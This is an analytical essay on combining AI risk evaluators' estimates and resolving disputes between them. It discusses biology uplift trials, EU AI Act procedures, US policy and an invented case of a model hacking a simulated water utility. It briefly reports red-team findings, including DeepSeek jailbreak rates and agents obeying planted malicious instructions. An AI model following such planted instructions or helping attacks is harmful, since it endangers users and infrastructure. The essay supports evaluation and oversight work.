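The evidence modestly favours both methods. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke tested performance weights on 33 studies, using questions that were not used to set the weights. Performance weights did better than equal weights in 26 studies on a measure that combined reliability with narrow ranges, but equal weights did better on reliability alone. A 1999 review by Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than an average of separate answers in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. In 2014 Ville Satopää and colleagues reported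 that a version of the logarithmic pool, pushed further from 50%, outperformed several common methods on forecasts of 69 geopolitical events by more than 1,300 people. None of this work tested AI evaluators, and geopolitical forecasters learn the right answers much sooner than someone who estimates the risk of an AI catastrophe.

A survey about AI and biology provides a closer test. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, describe how 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists predicted the result of a trial. The trial measured how many novices could finish three core laboratory tasks in eight weeks, with and without AI:

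| | Finish with AI | Finish without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 16% | 8% |
| Median virologist | 40% | 30% |
| Median of all 77 | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists made the worst predictions even though they knew the most about the work, perhaps because experts forget how hard it is for beginners. The ranking is weak evidence because it comes from a single trial with small groups, but it suggests that organisers should test how well experts predict before giving them weight for their credentials.

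The same people estimated the probability that humans would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The median was 0.3% overall and 0.18% among the 15 people who had done best on 12 questions with known answers. The choice of pooling formula could matter more than counting only the best scorers. The middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%. Pooling those two endpoints with equal weights gives 0.5% with the linear formula and 0.07% with the logarithmic one.

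Three months later, 65 of the respondents saw the trial's result and one another's forecasts, then answered again. Their estimates of the outbreak risk moved much closer together. This doesn't show that they became more accurate, and the survey can't separate the effect of the trial's result from that of seeing one another's forecasts.

### When majority votes contradict each other

Voting creates a further problem if evaluators vote on their reasons as well as their conclusion. Suppose three evaluators agree that a model is dangerous only if it can do serious harm and an attacker could get past its safeguards:

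| | Can it do serious harm? | Could an attacker get past the safeguards? | Is it dangerous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator X | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluator Y | Yes | No | No |
| Evaluator Z | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each evaluator is consistent, but the group accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. A chair who wants a particular answer could get it by choosing whether to put the premises or the conclusion to a vote. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule that treats all voters alike and all questions alike can guarantee consistent group answers, even when each voter's opinions are consistent.

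Asking evaluators for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If each "yes" in the table stands for 90% and each "no" for 10%, and each evaluator treats the two premises as independent, their probabilities that the model is dangerous average 33%. Averaging the evaluators' probabilities for each premise first, then multiplying the two averages, gives 40%.

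Before anyone knows the votes, the group should choose whether to vote on the premises or on the conclusion. Voting on premises is better when different evaluators are expert in different premises, because specialists in safeguards, for example, can then settle the question about safeguards. Voting on the conclusion is safer when the list of premises may be incomplete.

### Does AI help novices with dangerous biology?

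Researchers have reached apparently conflicting conclusions about whether AI helps untrained people do dangerous work in biology. They call such help "uplift". *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids the word as a main label, partly because different communities use it for different research questions. Much of the apparent conflict comes from researchers asking these different questions.

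By early 2025, AI did very well on written questions. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to METR (2026). The trial that Parry and colleagues' respondents tried to predict tested whether novices could turn such knowledge into laboratory work. CSIS also describes this trial.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading AI models. The participants worked for eight weeks on tasks that stood in for the steps of producing a virus. The staff who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

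The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. AI might therefore have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplied it by about 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the much lower rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

The four successes with AI don't prove uplift the way a break-in proves hacking ability, because five people succeeded without AI. Uplift is a difference between two rates, so evaluators have to estimate it by comparing groups.

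Hong and colleagues then pooled results across the tasks in their own trial. Their statistical model assumed that AI's effects on the tasks were related, so it used the results on each task to help estimate the effects on the others. This partial pooling moves uncertain estimates towards the overall average. The risk ratio for the core tasks became 1.32 (95% interval 0.69 to 2.35), and the model gave a 78% probability that AI had helped. For a new, similar task, the estimated risk ratio was 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62).

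The same data gave an estimate below 1 without pooling and above 1 with it. The pooled estimate uses more information, but Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, and participants could choose which tasks to attempt. The results suggest that AI in mid-2025 probably gave novices a small advantage, but the trial was too small to confirm it.

The effect was much larger on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Among the study's 57 participants, those with AI did better on seven of the eight sets, and overall accuracy was over 17% with AI, compared with about 5% without it. AI models working alone often scored higher still, so the novices were not getting the most out of them.

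Zhang and colleagues report this as 4.16 times the accuracy (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is an odds ratio. The share of correct answers was about three and a half times as high, which is the risk ratio. The two ratios can differ a lot when success is common. On the laboratory task where AI seemed to help most, 68.8% succeeded with it and 55.3% without it, which is a risk ratio of 1.25 but an odds ratio of about 1.8. Evaluators need to convert results to the same measure before comparing them.

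In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked 527 novices to plan imaginary attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, using either an unreleased Amazon model or ordinary internet search. At least two technical experts and two experts on how attackers operate rated each plan without knowing whether its author had used AI. If their scores differed widely, another expert also rated the plan, and the researchers averaged all the ratings. The model gave material uplift only for radiological weapons, and after Amazon changed it, it no longer exceeded the thresholds.

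For one criterion, the researchers took the lower of two expert panels' estimates instead of averaging them. They asked how likely the AI-assisted plans were to cause mass casualties and set a threshold of 4% for biology:

| Way of combining the panels | Estimate for biological plans | Above 4%? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical experts alone | 2.6% | No |
| Operational experts alone | 19.6% | Yes |
| Lower of the two (the researchers' rule) | 2.6% | No |
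| Linear pool | 11.1% | Yes |
| Logarithmic pool | 7.5% | Yes |

The choice to take the lower figure didn't change the overall verdict, because the model had to meet several other criteria and gave no material uplift in biology. Taking the lower figure is sensible if each panel judges only its own part of the plan, since a plan fails if either part fails. But both panels had instructions to judge the whole plan, so taking the lower figure means always siding with the less worried panel.

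*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a much smaller planning study from November 2026. Ten participants used a model called Beam and ten used Kimi, a Chinese model. Nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi users scored zero. The report concludes that neither model materially helps novices, but the sample is too small to support this. One of the ten Beam users scored above zero, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 40% for the true share. The participants also relied entirely on their assigned model, so the results can't show how either model compares with the internet alone.

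### Which of these results can be pooled

The random-effects formula gives a result for any set of numbers, including ones that should not be combined. Combining the odds ratios from Hong and colleagues' core tasks (0.78) and Zhang and colleagues' computer-based tasks (4.16) gives about 2.0, with an interval of 0.4 to 10. This figure describes neither laboratory work nor problem-solving on a computer. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, warns against directly comparing estimates from such different kinds of study.

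| Evidence | What it measures | What to pool it with |
|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Novices' success in a laboratory | Other laboratory trials with a group that had no AI |
| Zhang and colleagues | Novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks | Other studies of people on similar tasks |
| Gupta and colleagues | Experts' ratings of written plans | Other planning trials, after one panel has rated all the plans |
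| *Beam Model Technical Report* | Scores of people using two models | Other comparisons of the same models |

Pooling the three laboratory trials is reasonable but would add little for now, because Hong and colleagues' trial has almost 90% of the 171 participants and its result would dominate the average. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes one of the smaller trials, a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Gupta and colleagues list it as having ten participants and a trend in favour of AI. They list the other, an Anthropic trial, as having eight participants and finding no evidence of uplift.

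Tests of a model working alone belong in a different category. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of one in which the model predicts whether 21 unpublished experiments supported their hypotheses. A high score would show that the model knows a lot about biology, but not whether a novice could use that knowledge.

Evaluators can combine results that measure different things by treating them as steps in one process. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined one task from Hong and colleagues' trial. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 requested materials for the task and 12 finished it. The original records suggested that 56 of the 60 had chosen correctly, so a lack of hands-on skill looked like the main obstacle. The participants' notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable approach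 in their last attempt. The success rate was 41% among those 29, compared with 21% among the 56.

If better advice had led all 60 to a workable approach, and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 of the 77 would have finished instead of 12. This estimate is probably too high, because people who followed bad advice may also have been less skilled in the laboratory. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025. A pooled estimate based on the older trials could therefore be out of date even if every trial was sound.

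The sources of this evidence also overlap. Staff at SecureBio helped write the study by Zhang and colleagues and worked with RAND on the re-examination. They also wrote *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock, Mak and colleagues, 2026), which argues that lack of laboratory experience is a weak safeguard. Mak co-wrote both the re-examination and that essay. On the other side, the firm Nemesys Insights wrote the grading scheme for the Beam study, and several of Gupta's co-authors work there. These overlaps don't make the findings wrong, but someone who counts the findings as independent will be too confident in the combined result.

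### The dissenter who is right

The most serious objection to pooling is that it can hide a correct warning. Suppose four evaluators put the probability of danger at 1% and a fifth puts it at 60%. With equal weights, the linear pool is about 13%, the logarithmic pool is under 3% and the median is 1%. If the fifth evaluator is the only one who has seen the model's internal transcripts, the best estimate may be close to 60%, and all three methods give much lower figures.

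A single figure also hides how much the evaluators disagree. Two evaluators who both say 5% have the same average as one who says 0.1% and another who says 9.9%. In the second case, at least one of them is badly wrong, so it is much more valuable to find out why they disagree before releasing the model.

Defenders of pooling can reply that a decision-maker needs some way to use conflicting estimates, and that an informal judgement also weights the evaluators, but without stating the weights. The group can publish the pooled figure alongside each evaluator's estimate, evidence and reasons. It can also agree in advance to run a further test if the estimates differ widely, much as the Amazon study added another expert when ratings were far apart.

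In the dispute over hydroxyethyl starch, the dissenting members of the CMDh published their statement in 2018, so doctors and regulators could later check their prediction about the trials against the results. An AI evaluator's dissent can be checked in the same way only if the developer lets the evaluator publish the evidence behind it.

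## Who could decide between AI evaluators in different countries

An evaluator can warn the public about an AI model, but only someone with legal power over the developer can stop the model's release. Nobody has that power worldwide. The European Union has written procedures and deadlines into law for its own market, while the United States relies mostly on developers' promises.

### When EU countries disagree about an AI system

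The EU's AI Act has a dispute procedure similar to the one for drugs. It starts when a national market surveillance authority, which checks products on sale, has good reason to think an AI system threatens people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, the authority examines whether the system complies with the Act. If it doesn't, the authority orders the system's operator to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the operator fails to do so, the authority provisionally bans or restricts the system in its own country, then sends its reasons and the operator's arguments to the Commission and the other countries.

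If nobody objects to one country's restriction on an AI system, the restriction counts as justified and the other countries must restrict the system too. If another country or the European Commission objects, the Commission consults the country that acted and the operator, then decides whether the restriction was justified, according to the Commission's *Article 81*. If it was, every country restricts the system; otherwise, the first country lifts its restriction.

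| Step | Usual time limit | Time limit for practices the Act prohibits |
|---|---|---|
| The operator corrects the problem | 15 working days at most | 15 working days at most |
| Other countries or the Commission object | 3 months after the notification | 30 days after the notification |
| The Commission decides | 6 months after the notification | 60 days after the notification |

The same steps apply under Article 80 if a developer has wrongly classified its system as not high-risk. A country can also act against a high-risk system that meets every requirement but is still dangerous, and the European Commission then reviews the measure under Article 82.

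This differs from a drug referral in two ways. Silence counts as agreement, so a ban can spread to countries that have never tested the system. The Commission also judges the dispute itself, without a committee of national experts whose votes and dissents would later become public.

Countries have had little chance to use the procedure because their authorities still have few obligations to enforce. The rules for high-risk systems will apply from December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

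An amendment passed in 2026 also removes most frontier AI products from the procedure. Its text, in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), gives the AI Office, part of the Commission, sole responsibility for most systems whose provider also made the underlying model. ChatGPT is an example, because OpenAI makes both the product and the model. The exceptions include systems for critical infrastructure, the police and the courts.

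A national authority that suspects such a system breaks the law can send the AI Office a reasoned request to investigate. The AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will use its powers, and must give reasons if it won't. Those powers include inspecting offices, ordering the company to keep data and give access, and imposing fines. A national regulator worried about ChatGPT therefore can't ban it and force a decision within six months, though it could do so with a system that a smaller company built on someone else's model.

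### The Commission's powers over the models themselves

The Commission alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models, which underlie products such as ChatGPT. Its enforcement powers took effect in August 2026, and a scientific panel of independent experts can trigger them. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level.

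An alert needs the support of at least a simple majority of the panel under the rules on EUR-Lex. The AI Office must process a complete alert within two weeks and may close it without action, according to SpringLex (2025). If the office asks for more information, the two weeks start only when it receives it.

The Commission can then request documents under Article 91 and evaluate the model under Article 92. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it can require safeguards under Article 93. It can also tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

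Detailed rules for these evaluations have been in force since August 10, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. When the Commission demands access, it must specify the tools and the deadline. It may also specify how fast the model has to respond, which stops a developer from complying with a connection too slow for testing. The Commission can also bring in independent experts and fine a developer that refuses access.

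These are the strongest powers any authority has to resolve a dispute between AI evaluators in different EU countries. The Commission could obtain the model, repeat both tests and order the developer to act on the result. But Article 92 sets no deadline for finishing an evaluation, and one expert alone can't trigger an alert about a danger the others have missed. The Commission doesn't seem to have published a decision restricting a model under these powers yet, which isn't surprising after only four months.

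### What American authorities can do

Duball writes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the federal government continues to rely on self-regulation. The September 2026 accord set no dates, but the White House published some on December 3, and Stan (2026) lists them in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By December 31, each of the six companies is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor safety and announce a plan for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to check compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

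The government also finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but did not disclose the document, the metrics or the starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The document was still unpublished when CBS News later reported on it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outside evaluators can't tell whether they disagree with a federal test if they don't know what it measures.

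The obvious American body to settle a dispute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which the administration has renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the center gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Former officials said that the White House had asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. Supporters of the change hope that it will bring the center more influence and money, but critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings. Other governments would have the same reason to doubt the center's neutrality.

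State laws in California and New York help uncover dangers from AI models, but neither law sets up a body to decide between evaluators who disagree. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027.

Congress has several proposals before it. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan circulated a bipartisan draft called the Great American AI Act, and that OpenAI published its own plan for a federal framework. A leaked draft bill from Anthropic would have overridden much state law. According to Mowshowitz, the critic Nathan Calvin objected that it also set an enormously high bar for the federal government to block a dangerous model. A high bar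 would protect developers from a politically motivated ban, but it could also mean that one evaluator's credible warning was never enough to block a model if another evaluator disagreed.

### When governments run the same test

Ten founding members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU, launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Members ran three joint exercises in its first year, partly to find out why teams get different answers from the same test.

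The first was a small trial on Meta's Llama 3.1. In the second, which Singapore led in February 2025, teams tested two open models in ten languages, including English, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated over 6,000 prompts on topics such as violent crime and privacy, then had both people and an AI model judge the answers. The strength of the models' safeguards and the reliability of the AI judge both varied by language. An institute that used only the AI judge could therefore report a difference in safeguards between two languages that was partly due to the judge's errors.

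The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents for fraud, leaks of sensitive information and hacking. The participants focused on how to run such tests rather than how the models scored, which was sensible because elicitation strongly affects scores. But none of these exercises required governments to agree on whether a model was too dangerous to release, so they provide little evidence of how the network would handle a real dispute.

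British and American testers came closer to that question when they jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release in late 2024. o1 solved 45% of the 40 public hacking challenges the American team gave it, compared with 35% for the best earlier model in the test. The British team used a different set of 47 challenges, some of them private. Using two sets covered more ground than repeating one test, but a difference between the teams' scores could then come from the challenges, the teams' methods or both. The teams could have separated these causes by also running some of each other's challenges.

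### DeepSeek: evaluators who do not trust each other

China is not among the network's founding members, and American and Chinese evaluators mostly study each other's models from a distance. In September 2025 the American centre, then still called CAISI, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that they were less capable than the best American models, especially at software engineering and hacking, and much easier to misuse:

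| Test by CAISI | DeepSeek's R1-0528 | American comparison models |
|---|---|---|
| Overtly malicious requests answered after a common jailbreak (a trick to get past safeguards) | 94% | 8% |
| Likelihood that an AI agent follows malicious instructions planted in its task | 12 times as high on average | – |

CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models.

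Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, presented CAISI's report on DeepSeek as proof of American dominance and of the danger of relying on foreign AI, which made it look less like a neutral safety assessment. Critics also found faults in its comparison of DeepSeek with American models. Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, objected that the report offered no evidence of malicious code or of models secretly sending users' data to China. CAISI had also run DeepSeek's downloaded weights (the files that contain the trained model) on its own computers, without the filters in DeepSeek's online service. Most of the American models, unlike the open gpt-oss, were available only through their makers' services.

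DeepSeek reached a more favourable conclusion in a paper in *Nature* that month. It rated the safety of R1 itself as moderate, similar to that of OpenAI's older GPT-4o, and said that DeepSeek's filters raised the whole service to a higher standard. A developer has an interest in that conclusion, but it doesn't necessarily conflict with CAISI's, because people who download the model can run it without the filters that DeepSeek imposes on its website. CAISI's test is the better guide to what criminals could do with the weights, though ordinary users would learn more from a test of the full service.

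The Shanghai AI Laboratory had published a broader assessment in July 2025, sorting the risks of Chinese and American models into green, yellow and red zones. It placed none in the red zone, though it could not rule out the yellow zone for most models in biology and chemistry. The laboratory judged models against fixed levels of danger, whereas CAISI mainly compared DeepSeek with American rivals. Both reports could be right, because a model could be far easier to misuse than its rivals and still be below the Shanghai laboratory's red line.

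A separate study by METR gave some support to CAISI's findings about DeepSeek's capabilities. It found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models could work autonomously about as well as leading models from late 2024. METR is also American, but it depends on neither government and had no reason to please Lutnick.

Unequal access to models makes the distrust worse. American evaluators can download DeepSeek's models, but Anthropic refuses to sell its models to companies based in China, as Mowshowitz notes. Elon Musk has proposed that American and Chinese developers review each other's models, which would reduce this imbalance, but Curi reports that some people think fierce competition makes such reviews unlikely.

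### One dispute, two weeks before release

Governments could settle such disputes in several ways, and an invented case helps to compare them. Suppose a developer plans to release a model called Larch worldwide in two weeks. Institutes in two countries, Arden and Brill, each gave Larch 20 attempts to break into the same simulated water company. Arden's institute saw four successes and wants to stop the release, while Brill's saw none and has no objection.

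Neither institute knows that Arden spent $200 on each attempt while Brill spent only $20. They also don't know that in two of Arden's successes, Larch used a password that a technician had left in the simulation by mistake.

The results alone don't settle much. If both institutes had run the same test, the chance of all four successes falling in one set of runs would be about 11%. For the two genuine successes alone, the chance would be 49%.

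Larch also differs from a drug in that a ban in Arden alone would not protect people there. If France suspends a medicine, patients in France mostly stop taking it even if Germany still sells it. If Larch goes on sale in Brill, a hacker there can use it to attack a water company in Arden.

### Publish a joint statement of differences

The institutes could jointly explain why they disagree. Under EU law, if the European Food Safety Authority and another EU or national body reach conflicting scientific opinions, they must either resolve the conflict or publish a joint document about the contested points and the uncertainties in the data. The European Medicines Agency has a similar duty.

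EFSA used this procedure for bisphenol A, a chemical in some plastics and the linings of food cans. In April 2023 it lowered the amount that people could safely consume each day by a factor of 20,000. The German institute for risk assessment proposed a limit 1,000 times higher than EFSA's:

| Body | Daily limit per kilogram of body weight | Daily limit for a 70 kg adult |
|---|---|---|
| EFSA | 0.2 billionths of a gram | 14 billionths of a gram |
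| German institute | 200 billionths of a gram | 14,000 billionths of a gram |

EFSA based its limit on an increase in certain immune cells in mice. The German institute and the EMA doubted that this increase showed harm to people. EFSA published a joint document with each of them, which didn't resolve the disagreements but let readers see that the thousandfold gap depended largely on whether a change in mouse cells was enough to set a limit for humans. The Commission ended the practical dispute in December 2024 by banning the chemical from most materials that touch food.

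For Larch, a joint statement could work quickly. If the two teams compared their settings, they would probably notice the difference in budget on the first day. They would find the stray password only if Arden also shared its transcripts. The teams could leave technical details of the attack out of the published statement, so it would reveal few secrets.

Its weakness is that nobody would have to act on it. The developer could still release Larch on schedule after reading that it breaks into a water company for $200 a try. The work can also take a long time if neither side faces a deadline. EFSA published its final opinion on bisphenol A 16 months after the draft.

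### Accept a lead evaluator's finding

Countries could instead agree that one institute will test each model and that the others will accept its finding, much as EU countries are expected to accept a reference member state's assessment of a drug. This would save money and scarce expertise, and only one team would need access to the developer's secrets. It would also be the fastest way to reach a decision, because the testing institute's report would serve as the decision.

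But if Brill leads, Larch goes on sale and nobody finds out that $20 was too little. If Arden leads, the release stops partly because of a technician's mistake. Even an excellent lead makes such mistakes, as AISI's setup error in its Zero Energy tests shows. A developer that could choose the lead would prefer Brill, so the countries would have to assign it by lot or in rotation. Powerful countries might not accept that, because the United States, for example, would have to let a foreign institute decide whether an American company could release its most valuable product.

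A right to object would catch some mistakes, but the countries would then need a way to resolve each objection, which is the problem Arden and Brill started with.

### Put it to a vote of national experts

A vote can produce an answer even if the experts still disagree, and dissenters can record their reasons. It also gives smaller countries a say in decisions about models that affect them. But experts may vote in their government's interests, or neither side may get enough votes to win.

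In European disputes over food, the European Commission often has to decide alone. When national officials can't reach the required majority, an appeal committee votes, and it usually fails to reach a decision too, according to Chatzopoulou, Leiva Eriksson and Eriksson (2020) in *Improving Risk Assessment in the European Food Safety Authority*. In 2023, after two inconclusive votes, the Commission renewed its approval of the weedkiller glyphosate for ten years. The World Health Organization's cancer agency had called glyphosate probably carcinogenic, but the European Food Safety Authority had not, and more than a million people had earlier signed a petition to ban it.

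Chatzopoulou and colleagues argue that drug disputes are less political than food disputes partly because experts from every country take part in the scientific assessment. In food disputes, the countries as a group have no say until EFSA has finished its assessment, when they vote on what to do. This is a good reason to involve national experts in AI tests early. Public attitudes probably also explain part of the difference, because people accept genetic engineering more readily in medicine than in food.

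Suppose 12 countries vote on whether to delay the sale of Larch under the EU's qualified majority rule, which requires 55% of countries with 65% of the population. Seven countries vote for a delay, which is enough, but they have only 55% of the population, so the vote fails. The opponents of a delay have no qualified majority either. Unless the countries have agreed in advance what happens after a failed vote, Larch goes on sale. The countries could hold the vote within two weeks, but 12 delegations would need to see confidential reports, and few voters would have time to understand them.

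### Give a standing panel the raw transcripts

A permanent group of experts could examine the evidence directly. The EU's scientific panel comes closest to this, but it can only raise an alert, which the AI Office may close. A stronger panel would have the right to read every institute's full transcripts and to use the model.

This design would do best at explaining the Larch dispute. The panel would find the stray password in the transcripts and discount two of Arden's successes, but the other two would still show that Larch can break in. To check this, Brill's institute could repeat the 20 attempts for $4,000, or $200 each. If the true success rate is 10%, the institute would have an 88% chance of seeing at least one success. It could run the attempts at the same time and finish well before the release date.

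That timetable works only if the panel already has members with security clearance, a safe place to work and a right of access to the model. Setting this up can take years. The AI Act's detailed rules for access came two years after it entered into force in August 2024. Bengio and colleagues list secure access for independent evaluators as a research priority. Their document has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, some of them at Chinese laboratories and universities, so the idea has support on both sides, even if the means of providing such access don't exist yet.

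Secrecy is the biggest obstacle. The transcripts may contain working attacks and the developer's trade secrets, and a government may refuse to show either to foreign experts. A small panel that works in private could make a mistake that nobody outside can catch. The panel could report that Larch breaks into a small water company for about $2,000 per success (ten attempts at $200 each), but governments would have to decide whether that much danger is acceptable.

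### Let the most cautious evaluator prevail until a review

Under a cautious rule, Arden's objection alone would hold Larch back everywhere until someone had reviewed it. The rule would take effect immediately, and Arden could invoke it without first sharing confidential evidence. It would also give the developer and Brill a good reason to help find out why the results differ. Article 79 allows something similar within one country, because the authority's ban stays in force while the others argue.

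The rule is hard to defend if many evaluators can use it. Suppose ten institutes test a harmless model and each has a 5% chance of wrongly calling it dangerous. If their errors are independent, at least one will do so about 40% of the time. A government could also use the rule as a pretext to hold back a foreign rival's model. The American reports on DeepSeek show how easily safety and national competition become mixed.

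A short deadline for the review would limit both problems. If the hold expired after 30 days unless the reviewers confirmed it, a false alarm over Larch would delay the release by about two weeks. A review that took as long as the Commission may take under Article 81 would hold the model back for six months, and the developer might have replaced it by then.

| Design | What happens to Larch on the planned release date | Who sees confidential material |
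|---|---|---|
| Joint statement | The developer decides, with a warning on record | The two institutes |
| Lead evaluator | Goes on sale if Brill leads, blocked if Arden leads | One institute |
| Vote of national experts | Goes on sale after a failed vote | Twelve delegations |
| Standing panel | Governments decide, with the error corrected | The panel |
| Most cautious evaluator | Blocked until the review | Arden's institute, then the reviewers |

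### A combination that could work

For countries that trust each other, a combination is probably best. Arden's objection would delay Larch's release by up to 30 days, and a panel would examine the transcripts and order the repeat test. The institutes would then publish any remaining disagreements. Before the process starts, the governments would have to agree on how cheap an attack must be for a model to count as too dangerous, and on whose view prevails if they disagree about the result. Otherwise, Brill could accept all the panel's findings and still let the developer release Larch, and Arden's water companies would bear part of the risk.

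The United States and China are unlikely to accept each other's holds or share raw transcripts of attacks. A joint statement would require much less of them, because neither would have to obey the other. Curi reports that in September 2026 Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, saw an opening for safety talks with Beijing. The two countries' evaluators could begin with a DeepSeek model that both can download. Each team would run the other's prompts, with and without DeepSeek's filters, and they would publish the results that still differed.
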